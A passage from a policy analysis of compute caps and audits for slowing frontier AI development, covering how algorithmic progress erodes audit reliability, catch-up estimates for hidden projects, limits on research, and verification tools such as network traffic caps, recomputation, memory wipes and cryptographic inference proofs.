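The calculation leaves out several ways China could catch up faster. China could combine the compute of several companies in one project, or obtain more chips if export controls failed. It could also steal a finished model, which might immediately erase the American lead. Parrack therefore wants companies to use the slower period to improve their security, which a compute audit does not guarantee.

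Lifland thinks it would take many years to reduce the risk to a very low level, far longer than the American lead allows. On that view, a domestic audit is mainly useful for gaining time to negotiate with China. If the negotiations failed, the United States could raise its cap, and companies could quickly return their chips to research. But a purely domestic audit would not cover Chinese labs, so Washington would need other evidence to judge how close China was and when to speed up.

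## Why the same audits become less reliable after a few years

At first, an auditor can miss a few percent of a company's compute without much risk, because a company that cheats can't do much with so little. As algorithms improve, it can do more with the same few percent. An audit could therefore stay as accurate as it was in its first year and still give less protection each year.

### How quickly the margin shrinks

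Suppose algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given capability by g every year. A capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start then takes, after t years,

10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ FLOP.

The table uses g = 3 and g = 10, two of the rates researchers have proposed. It also gives the number of H100s needed to complete the training in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Years | FLOP at g = 3 | H100s at g = 3 | FLOP at g = 10 | H100s at g = 10 |
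|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 10²³ | 32 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 10²² | 3 |

Satellite images are dependable only for finding sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. The run needs fewer than that after about a year at g = 3 and after six months at g = 10. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be really difficult to find. The run needs fewer than 100 chips after more than five years at g = 3 and after two and a half years at g = 10.

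Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at g = 3. Steady progress would give a regulator time to notice that the rule was failing, but a single large discovery might come without warning.

The same reasoning shows how long a small hidden project has to wait. If it has a share h of the compute that the frontier project used at the start, it can match that project's original capability after

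t = ln(1/h) ÷ ln(g) years.

If the hidden project's own compute grows by a factor u each year, ln(g × u) replaces ln(g).

| Share of the starting frontier's compute (h) | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 3, hidden compute doubling yearly | g = 10, hidden compute doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 1% | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
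| 0.1% | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |

For a given g, a better search for hidden chips delays the project by a fixed amount of time. Cutting the hidden share from 5% to 1% delays it by a year and a half at g = 3, but by only eight months at g = 10.

These times are for matching the old frontier, which may do little harm if the old models were already on sale. To reach a capability that needs ten times as much compute as the starting frontier, the hidden project needs another 2.1 years at g = 3, or one more year at g = 10. The declared developers also keep advancing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an "access effect", by which more people can afford a given capability, from a "performance effect", by which everyone gets more from the compute they have. Large developers can therefore stay ahead while dangerous capabilities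 spread to others.

### Testing the assumptions

The basic formula assumes that undeclared compute does not grow. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the world's stock of AI chips grows about tenfold in the three years to the start of 2029. If a constant share of that stock went unmonitored, the amount of unmonitored compute would more than double every year, so the right-hand columns of the table may be more realistic. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and refuse to open military data centres to inspectors.

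The hidden stock of chips could also shrink. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, and that inspectors can track new chips from the factory much more easily than they can find old ones. If inspectors start tracking new chips early, a hidden project will struggle to replace those that wear out.

The formula also assumes that **the advances reach the project**. This is certainly true of a developer cheating on its own cap, since it already has its own discoveries. A foreign or independent project has to rely on publications, departing employees or theft, and good security would slow it down. But it also has an advantage over a frontier developer because it can copy. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows that progress may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier, with distillation as an example. So g could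 be higher for a project that is catching up than for one at the frontier.

A project that obtains a finished model hardly needs to wait. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. Adapting a model pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore take less than 10²⁴ FLOP, even on the first day of the audit. MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, a tenth of its limit for new ones.

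Finally, the advances have to **work at the project's scale**. Gundlach and colleagues now estimate that efficiency improved about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for a run of 10²² FLOP, or 2.1 times a year. For very small models, they can account for less than a 100-fold improvement, or about 1.5 times a year. At that slower rate, a project with 1% of the frontier's compute would need eleven years to catch up.

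This is less reassuring than it sounds, because their small models took only about 10¹⁵ FLOP to train. One percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a hundred times the larger run in their comparison. A hidden project with 10²⁴ FLOP could use almost everything developers had learned by 2023. The only discoveries it couldn't benefit from are those that help only at still larger scales, and nobody knows how common those will be.

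In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested individual techniques on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three techniques that they expected to help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model, but only 1.8 in the larger. Two others made the smaller model less efficient and had little effect on the larger one's efficiency. They conclude that limits on hardware can't prevent all progress, which seems right. But the smaller gain in the larger model suggests that some discoveries from small experiments will help less at scale.

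### How far research depends on compute

A cap on R&D compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. By the formula Tadepalli uses, a 15% cap slows software progress to about 52% of its former rate if labour stays the same. If everyone working on algorithms slowed by that much, g would fall from 3 to 1.8, or from 10 to 3.3. A project with 1% of the frontier's compute would then need 8 years to catch up in the first case and 3.9 years in the second, nearly twice as long as before.

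The historical record suggests a weaker effect. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, or a limit of eight H100s per developer, would have allowed about half of them. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in a little over a day. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though some needed many chips to test.

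These figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later work that proved the ideas at scale, reinforcement learning, and anything that closed companies kept secret. No company can test only the ideas that will succeed, so an innovation takes more compute than the published figures show. But researchers short of compute would probably waste less of it.

Research also takes more compute each year. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP per innovation grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and researchers would typically have about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress noticeably. A 15% cap on a company with 100,000 H100s is much looser, since it leaves enough R&D compute for about 16 such sets of experiments a month. If the company's chips multiply fourfold a year, as Anthropic's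 compute spending has, a cap on the share lets research compute grow faster than the compute needed per innovation, while a cap on the total would get tighter over time.

It is unclear whether AI researchers could make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily one can replace the other (their elasticity of substitution). In its baseline model, they are strong substitutes. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero, so extra researchers achieve little without extra compute. The data are too limited to determine which model is right.

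Under an R&D cap, the optimistic answer doesn't depend entirely on the second model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate possible bottlenecks, and a cap restricts all three. An AI researcher can replace an experiment only if the company has enough compute to run the AI researcher.

A cap probably extends the time the audit stays reliable, but by less than the doubling above suggests, because it restrains only the companies it covers. Universities, start-ups and foreign developers would keep working on algorithms, and anyone with a few servers could have developed half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue.

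### What companies learn and what they save up

An audit also becomes less reliable because the same people go through it repeatedly. Casper and colleagues warn that technical ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes. A company that reports every two weeks gets 52 chances in two years to learn which descriptions satisfy the auditor. Without anyone planning to deceive, managers may notice that projects described as safety work get compute more easily, and describe more projects that way. The AI Futures Project expects most safety research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities, so many of those descriptions will be partly true.

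The sampling formula shows how much this could matter. If a company with a 15% cap hides another 6% of its compute, and checking a false entry exposes it half the time, thirty checks have a 66% chance of exposing at least one. The chance falls to 19% if the company's descriptions improve until checking exposes only one false entry in ten. Auditors learn too, and after two years they will know the company's normal ratios. They could also redraw the categories to undo some of what the company has learned, but they could then no longer compare new reports with old ones.

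Unused research is a different problem because it can accumulate while the company obeys every rule. Lifland calls this a "software overhang." Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for two years, while research continues at g = 3. The first new run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the old methods. If the developer had also quadrupled its chips each year and the regulator then lifted the limit, the developer could make the run 16 times as large. Its effective compute would rise 144-fold in a single step, even though an accurate audit would have shown full compliance until then.

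An R&D cap leaves less research unused, but plenty of chips remain available. A company that raised the share of its compute used for research from 15% back to 64% would have more than four times as much research compute within days. The AI Futures Project worries about this more for international agreements than for domestic rules, since more spare compute would build up during an agreement that lasted for years before collapsing.

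### Smaller sites and weaker support

Better methods for training across separate sites would add to the effect of algorithmic progress. MIRI argues that a technician would expose a hidden network, but assumes the network would have tens of thousands of small sites. If the compute needed fell ninefold in two years, the network might need only thousands of sites, or hundreds if it fell a hundredfold. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for the data traffic between sites, but thinks a competent operator might be able to disguise it.

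Political support may weaken for reasons unrelated to the audit's quality. Barnett expects people and businesses to depend more on AI as it improves, investors to build data centres on the assumption that progress will continue, and AI companies to gain money and influence they can use to lobby. Job losses or misuse could instead strengthen public support. A government also has less reason to keep restraining its own AI development if it suspects that a rival is cheating. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might eventually have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

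### Which causes matter first

In the first two years, the audited companies are the most likely to undermine the audits. They can mislabel research from the first day, and they get better at it with every report. Chips that were hidden when the audit began are also an immediate problem, particularly if whoever holds them has a finished model to adapt. Algorithmic progress is a problem this early only if g is high. At g = 10, a project with 1% of the frontier's compute catches up with the old frontier in two years. At g = 3, it takes more than four years.

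After that, algorithmic progress matters at either rate, and several other causes make the problem worse. Growth in undeclared chips shortens the time before audits become less reliable, dispersed training makes the remaining chips harder to find, and unused research makes the consequences more serious if the rule ends. Political support could fail at any time, though the pressure on it will probably grow as what companies are forgoing becomes more commercially valuable.

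Barnett also ranks the causes by how easily a government could undo them. Company influence and a state's refusal to accept inspectors are reversible. Losing track of chips and advances in distributed training are difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress is almost impossible to, since nobody can make researchers forget a technique. Barnett sees no clear point of no return, so governments could wait too long without knowing it. This is an argument for setting an audit's expiry date at the start rather than relying on the auditor to notice when the method has stopped working.

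### Lowering the thresholds

The obvious remedy is to lower training-compute thresholds as algorithms improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that, with fixed algorithms, a developer can't stay below a threshold without getting a worse model. The threshold therefore works well for a while, but somebody has to keep updating it. If California divided its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by three every year, it would fall to the EU's current threshold in about two years and to MIRI's limit in about four. If California divided it by ten every year, it would reach the EU's threshold in one year and MIRI's limit in two.

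An error in g compounds quickly. If the regulator assumed 3 and the true figure was 10, then after two years a run at the lowered threshold would be equivalent to one at eleven times the intended limit. Audits could help estimate g, because auditors have the companies' compute figures and evaluators have the capability scores. Each year they could find the least compute that any audited company used to reach a given score and compare it with the previous year's figure.

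Legislatures are too slow to update compute limits every year. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of a technical body could immediately lower the FLOP thresholds or the permitted size of unmonitored clusters if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it, and either country could veto it. This process is fast enough to respond to a sudden discovery, but the veto lets either government block a change that would hurt its own companies.

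Lower thresholds also affect more people, because the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster has to fall along with the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues already mention halving their limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. If g stayed at 3 for long enough, ordinary computers would become powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and say it would be wrong to try.

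### Limiting research

The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress directly. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on AI research to restrain development for more than a few months. In MIRI's draft treaty, an international body would classify research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would monitor research classified as controlled and ban research classified as prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The treaty would also restrict research into training across separate sites and into more efficient AI chips.

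Inspectors could check some of this through the training runs that remain legal. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. For the rest, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could plausibly keep in touch with that many people. It would be much harder to keep in touch with the roughly 70,000 who attend the top AI conferences, or with researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement.

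A ban on AI research would seriously harm free inquiry, and Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so it remains unsettled whether the law is constitutional. A ban on AI research would affect far more people than the nuclear law does, and much of the knowledge is already public.

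For an international agreement, the AI Futures Project recommends publishing all AI research, partly to make verification easier. But publication would also give every advance to anyone with hidden chips, as the catch-up formula assumes. Secrecy would slow those projects but make declared research harder to check. A government can't fully have both easier verification and slower hidden projects, and which matters more depends on how much undeclared compute it thinks exists.

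Limits on researchers would also become much less effective once AI systems could do the research. Inspectors can interview a few thousand people about their work, but a company could run many more AI researchers on its own chips. The auditor would then have to account for internal inference again, with a smaller margin for error than when the audit began.

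## What a durable arrangement would need

Lower thresholds and limits on research would keep compute rules useful for longer, but an auditor working from company records would still mostly produce totals. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for checks between rival states, argues that totals are too coarse to rule out covert development. Even a correct figure for a model's training FLOP, or for the split between training and inference, reveals little about what a particular machine was doing on a given day. A lasting arrangement needs evidence about individual computing jobs from equipment that the inspected company or state can't secretly alter.

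*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an essay by Amodo Design, a hardware firm that builds such equipment, gives examples of what a developer might want to prove, such as that a set of chips is doing only inference and no training.

The monitoring equipment doesn't need to be perfect, because a cheat could also train on chips that escape monitoring altogether. If those chips make up 0.1% of the world's AI compute, the cheat could train on them at up to a thousandth of the world's full speed. Once the equipment makes secret training in monitored data centres a thousand times slower, improving it further gains little, because the unmonitored chips become the easier route. If 1% of compute escapes monitoring, a hundredfold slowdown is enough.

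### Limits on network traffic

Large data centres house their chips in cabinets called racks, which can each hold several dozen chips. Training needs far more traffic between racks than inference does, so a cap on that traffic can severely limit training while barely affecting inference.

For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, an update comes to one terabyte. Under a cap of 10 MB per second, sending it takes

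10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours.

An ordinary training run sends an update roughly every ten seconds.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested a stricter cap of 1 MB per second on two machines with two Nvidia A100s each. Training sent 1 to 3 GB per second between the machines, at least 100,000 times the text inference average of about 10 kB per second. Among inference tasks, image generation came closest to the cap, at about 700 kB per second. Video needed less because each clip takes so much computing. Loading the model at the start exceeded the cap, so the rules would need an exception for it.

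Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which machines work alone for hundreds of steps before combining their results. It cut the traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. Under the cap of 1 MB per second, even 100 GB takes 28 hours to send, whereas the ordinary run could send its 10 TB in about an hour without the cap. They conclude that the cap withstands basic attempts to get round it.

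The margin may be much smaller at frontier scale. If the compression that worked for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, also worked for a trillion-parameter model, a 10 MB cap would slow training only about tenfold. Nobody knows whether the compression would work at that scale, because Covenant-72B was trained using 20 copies of the model at once, and a frontier data centre would need thousands.

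Caps on data transfer are cheap and expose almost no secrets, since the auditor counts bytes without reading them. But in the prototype, the operator runs the counting software and vouches that it covers every link, so inspectors would have to trace the cables or rely on separate devices. Amodo Design has built a prototype that caps each tray of chips using the tray's own network processor.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

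A cap limits how much data leaves a rack, whatever the data contains. An inspector can check the contents by recomputation, which means running a sample of the declared work again. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which taps on the network cables record what enters and leaves a group of chips. The operator commits to those records before the inspector picks some at random, and a separate machine then runs the declared model on the same input. If the operator had sent out pieces of a training run disguised as answers, the new outputs wouldn't match the recorded ones.

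Sampling keeps the cost down. Suppose the checking machine has 1% of the site's compute and, because it has to imitate another kind of chip, works a tenth as efficiently. It can then rerun one output in a thousand. The chance that k false outputs all escape is

0.999ᵏ,

which is 37% for 1,000 false outputs and 5% for 3,000. Smuggling out a useful amount of training data would normally take far more than that.

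An exact match is hard to get because AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. The operator has to fix that order throughout the software, and any update can break the match. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, two AI developers, already use repeatable software for training, and Thinking Machines reports that it slows training by about 5%.

If the match is only approximate, an operator can hide data, such as the practice attempts that reinforcement learning needs, in the differences. Current prototypes are about a hundred times too loose by the standard mentioned earlier from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*. The essay leaves open whether governments could quickly build anything good enough.

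Recomputation also creates a trust problem, because somebody has to control the checking machine. If the inspector controls it, the operator will worry that its own secrets could leak. The system overview proposes keeping the machine in a room with no connection to the outside. Even if 1,000 bits leaked per second, a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to leak, but a one-page description of a new training method would take less than half a minute.

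If the operator controls the machine instead, the inspector can't read the program it runs. One proposal is to limit how much input and computation any single output may depend on. A very long customer request might contain a million tokens, while even a modest pretraining run uses a trillion, so the limit could be set well above the first and well below the second.

### Wiping the memory

A rack used for secret training gradually builds up a changed model in its memory. Regularly wiping the memory would destroy that model. To prove the memory has been wiped, the operator fills it with specified data, which leaves no room for anything else. The inspector then asks for random pieces of that data back within a time limit. Afterward, the rack reloads an approved model.

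Wipes are most useful together with a traffic cap. A rack limited to 10 MB per second can send 3 GB of a one-terabyte update, or 0.3%, in the five minutes before a wipe erases the rest.

Amodo Design's first test fell far short. Wiping one rack took about 24 hours and left roughly 110 TB of storage that a determined operator could still have used, most of it spare capacity inside solid-state drives. Keeping the drives outside the racks might cut the time to about 43 minutes. If a rack were wiped this way after every six hours of service, it would lose 11% of its working time and could still send 216 GB between wipes. Unless wipes become much faster, they will probably supplement the other checks rather than replace them.

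### Proofs of inference

Cryptography could let an inspector check a sample without seeing the model or trusting a checking machine. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype the company released in November. The provider first commits to a model, in effect publishing a fingerprint of it. The provider can then generate a short proof, called a zkSNARK, that this model produced a given answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the model's weights. Anthropic presents this mainly as a way for customers to confirm that nobody has substituted another model, but adds that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules.

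Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of proving an answer at 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or mixture of experts, models use only part of the model for each token.) A company might therefore need 95 chips for each one that serves customers if it had to prove every answer. Here too, sampling makes the overhead manageable. A site that set aside 0.1% of its compute could prove about one answer in 95,000, and a company that faked 300,000 answers would have only a 4% chance of escaping every check. The overhead also seems to be falling fast. Earlier in 2026, proving one token from a tiny model could take over a million times as long as generating it, though that test used a different method.

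A proof confirms that a particular model gave a particular answer, but the chips may also have done other work, so the inspector still needs network taps or memory wipes to limit that work. Errors in proof software are another risk, and have let false statements pass in other systems. Anthropic relies on formal verification to make its system more trustworthy. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof about the software.

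### Chips and buildings that both sides trust

Auditing would be simpler if the chips themselves could report what they did. Many recent chips have a protected area that can sign a statement about the software they are running. But researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, and a Chinese inspector would also have to trust that Nvidia hadn't given the signing keys to the American operator.

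A more ambitious design puts each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor, whose plans anyone can inspect, to verify its work. This design has made little visible progress since it was first proposed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes an alternative in which each side needs to trust only a few very simple devices of its own, which do jobs such as fingerprinting records and blocking unauthorised data.

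*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the checking in a data centre that both states have verified. The centre could be in a neutral country, and inspectors from each side would examine its hardware and code. A state could then submit confidential records, and the centre would return only an agreed answer, such as whether a sampled job broke the rules.

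Such a centre could be small, since it would process only samples. Checking one output in a thousand from a site with 100,000 chips takes 100 chips, or 1,000 if the centre's hardware is a tenth as efficient. The main difficulty would be convincing each of two intelligence agencies that the other had not hidden anything in the building.

### Will the tools arrive in time?

Rough audits might provide a year or two. The published estimates for something better range from well within that period to well beyond it.

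| Arrangement | Estimated preparation |
|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection (AI Frontiers) | No new technology |
| Quickly built checks on inference (*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*) | About a year, if they work at all |
| Plan A's verification technology | One to two years |
| Hardware for checks between states (some experts cited by the UN board) | Two years, though others think it impossible |
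| Rules on all data centre computing (Harack and colleagues) | A few years; their comparison assumes five |

The Plan A figure comes from *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the plan. If governments began serious work on the day the first audit started, the faster options could be ready just as the audits became unreliable. The slower estimate from Harack and colleagues would leave a gap of three or four years.

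There are reasons to doubt the faster estimates. Amodo Design dates the field's beginning to a paper published in 2020, a month before GPT-3, so researchers have been working on verification for more than six years. The firm has also reviewed the engineering that Plan A's approach requires. According to a summary in the notes to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, it rated four tasks as active, six as not started and seven as not on track, and was uncertain about memory wipes. More money could speed up the work considerably, since few people are doing it, but nobody can test a data centre's worth of equipment against skilled attackers in a few weeks.

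### Three whole designs

Plan A, MIRI's draft treaty, and the Oxford scheme by Harack and colleagues combine these tools in different ways. All three assume that the United States and China don't trust each other.

| | Plan A | MIRI's agreement | Oxford scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Delay superintelligence until 2040 while AI keeps advancing | Stop dangerous advances but keep today's applications | Verify whatever rules states choose |
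| Chips | About 98.5% tracked, in audited "whitesites" | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility | Small data centres covered as well as large ones |
| Main checks | Inference only at first, then verified training | Chip tracking, inspectors and very low training limits | Special hardware in data centres and a jointly verified one |
| AI research | Published | Restricted, with some of it banned | Not limited by the scheme itself |
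| Secrecy | Very little | Some, but inspectors follow researchers | As much as possible |

Plan A permits the most development. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* describes rapid scaling in the early 2030s, a pause in the mid-2030s when AI systems reach the level of human geniuses, and then the deployment of millions of these systems. The AI Futures Project would let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. It would also have the two countries accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI chips. The threat is meant to discourage cheating even where verification is weak, but it would also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

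MIRI's agreement needs the least new technology. If almost nobody is allowed to train a large model, inspectors can treat any large training run as a violation without judging what it was for. But the agreement is harder politically, because governments would have to move nearly all advanced chips into monitored buildings, police research, and give up most of the economic gains from better models for as long as it lasted.

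Harack and colleagues deliberately based the Oxford scheme on pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that training across many sites works almost as well as training at one, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty must also cover. A scheme that works under those conditions should also work under easier ones. Planning for the harder conditions helps explain why the Oxford scheme would take longer to build.

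They also rate what states could verify today and after five years of serious effort. Rules on computing in data centres are unverifiable today but would become verifiable. A system for detecting AI emergencies is also unverifiable today but might become verifiable, while detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify. States could already verify that they were pooling resources in a joint project. That suggests building a shared verification centre early, as a joint project, even before there is a treaty for it to serve.

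Most of this would be excessive for a domestic cap. The case for the Oxford scheme's costly secrecy is much stronger for an agreement between two states, since neither would let the other's inspectors read its military's records.

### Inference only, or training too

Plan A's approach of verifying inference first and training later has become popular among people who work on verification. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference. Lui is concerned about what happens if the inference tools are the only ones that exist, but doesn't consider them useless or want everyone to switch to training, which is arguably harder to verify.

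Inference is easier to verify than training. To rerun an answer, the checking machine needs an approved model and a few megabytes of input. To rerun a single training step of a frontier model, it might need 10 to 20 TB of stored data and the developer's training code, which is among its most valuable secrets. Traffic caps don't help with training, because permitted training needs the same fast network as forbidden training. Cryptographic proofs are also further off for training than for inference. Earlier systems could handle inference or light fine-tuning, but not the full training of a frontier model.

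But an inference-only agreement forbids a lot that governments may want to allow. A developer couldn't retrain a model to fix a dangerous fault, and safety researchers couldn't test ideas that require training. Pressure to resume training would grow every month. Without a way to check training, governments would eventually have to choose between extending an unpopular pause and letting training resume almost unchecked. Research on training checks is therefore worth funding now, even if inference checks are ready first.

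Checking inference alone also doesn't stop all AI development on the monitored chips. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so a hidden site could use answers from an approved model to train its own. The inspector could confirm that each answer was genuine without knowing how the customer used it.

A compute cap makes the choice less stark, because a company could put different kinds of work in different buildings. After the cut in research, Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company uses 63% of its compute to serve customers and check for misuse, nearly all of it inference. Inspectors could put traffic caps and network taps on the buildings used for this work. Auditors would then have to examine only the remaining 37% by hand, including the permitted training. The company could no longer lend idle customer-serving chips to its researchers overnight, which would cost it some flexibility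 but also remove a kind of transfer that auditors find hard to follow.

### Discoveries that no hardware can stop

Critics of Plan A object that somebody might find a fundamentally more efficient way to train AI, perhaps with very little compute. A cap on network traffic set for today's models wouldn't stop a method that hardly used the network, and chip tracking wouldn't prevent a researcher from working out the idea on paper.

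Defenders of Plan A reply that it also tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that most past progress depended on scale. Work by Gundlach and colleagues supports the second point for progress up to 2023, but it can't rule out a discovery that doesn't depend on scale. Publishing all research might give governments early warning of such a discovery, but it would also help hidden projects.

Limiting a cheat's hardware still delays it when algorithms improve at an ordinary pace. Suppose better monitoring cut the compute available to a cheat from 5% to 0.1% of the starting frontier's. Under the catch-up formula, the cheat would then take 3.6 years longer to match that frontier if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 1.7 years longer if they improve tenfold. According to its summary, Plan A assumes about ten years before compute that nobody can track becomes a feasible route. That is plausible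 if algorithms improve threefold a year but looks optimistic if they improve tenfold.

MIRI's limits on research are the most direct response to this objection, but they also interfere most with ordinary scientific work. A government that rejects them should treat the hardware as a way to extend the delay, and decide in advance what it would do if a much more efficient method appeared.

### Moving from rough audits to instruments

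The two approaches can overlap. An auditor could require companies to commit to their job logs from the first report, which would make later sampling more reliable without new equipment. Meanwhile, the inventory could grow to include a map of the cables between racks, so that inspectors would know where caps and taps need to go.

The next step would be a trial in one building used only to serve customers. Traffic caps are a sensible place to start because they are cheap and reveal little. A hostile test team would try to train a model there while the ordinary audit continued. If the instruments and the records disagreed, the auditor would learn which was wrong before anyone depended on either. Once the two matched closely enough, the auditor could add recomputation, and proofs could replace some of it as they came to require less computation.

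Relying on the equipment between states, where attackers are more capable, would make sense only after that. The diplomatic work can begin much sooner. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. David (in Somerville) expects that tools that are closer to ready would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely.

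If the tools are late, a regulator can keep a domestic cap working for a while by tightening it. If the audit's error grew from six percentage points to ten, the regulator would have to lower a 15% cap to 11% to keep a cheat's real share at no more than 21%. At fifteen points, the cap would have to fall to 6%, and honest companies would have good reason to call it unfair. More inspectors with fuller access, as in whole-lab inspection, could keep the error lower for longer.

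An international agreement has less room for adjustment. Without tools that both sides accept, governments could keep most large data centres switched off, accept a growing risk of undetected cheating, or end the limits. Ending them suddenly would release the unused chips and research, so an agreement should include a schedule for raising the limits gradually. The parties would need to settle that schedule at the start, while neither knows which will be ahead if the tools do not arrive.
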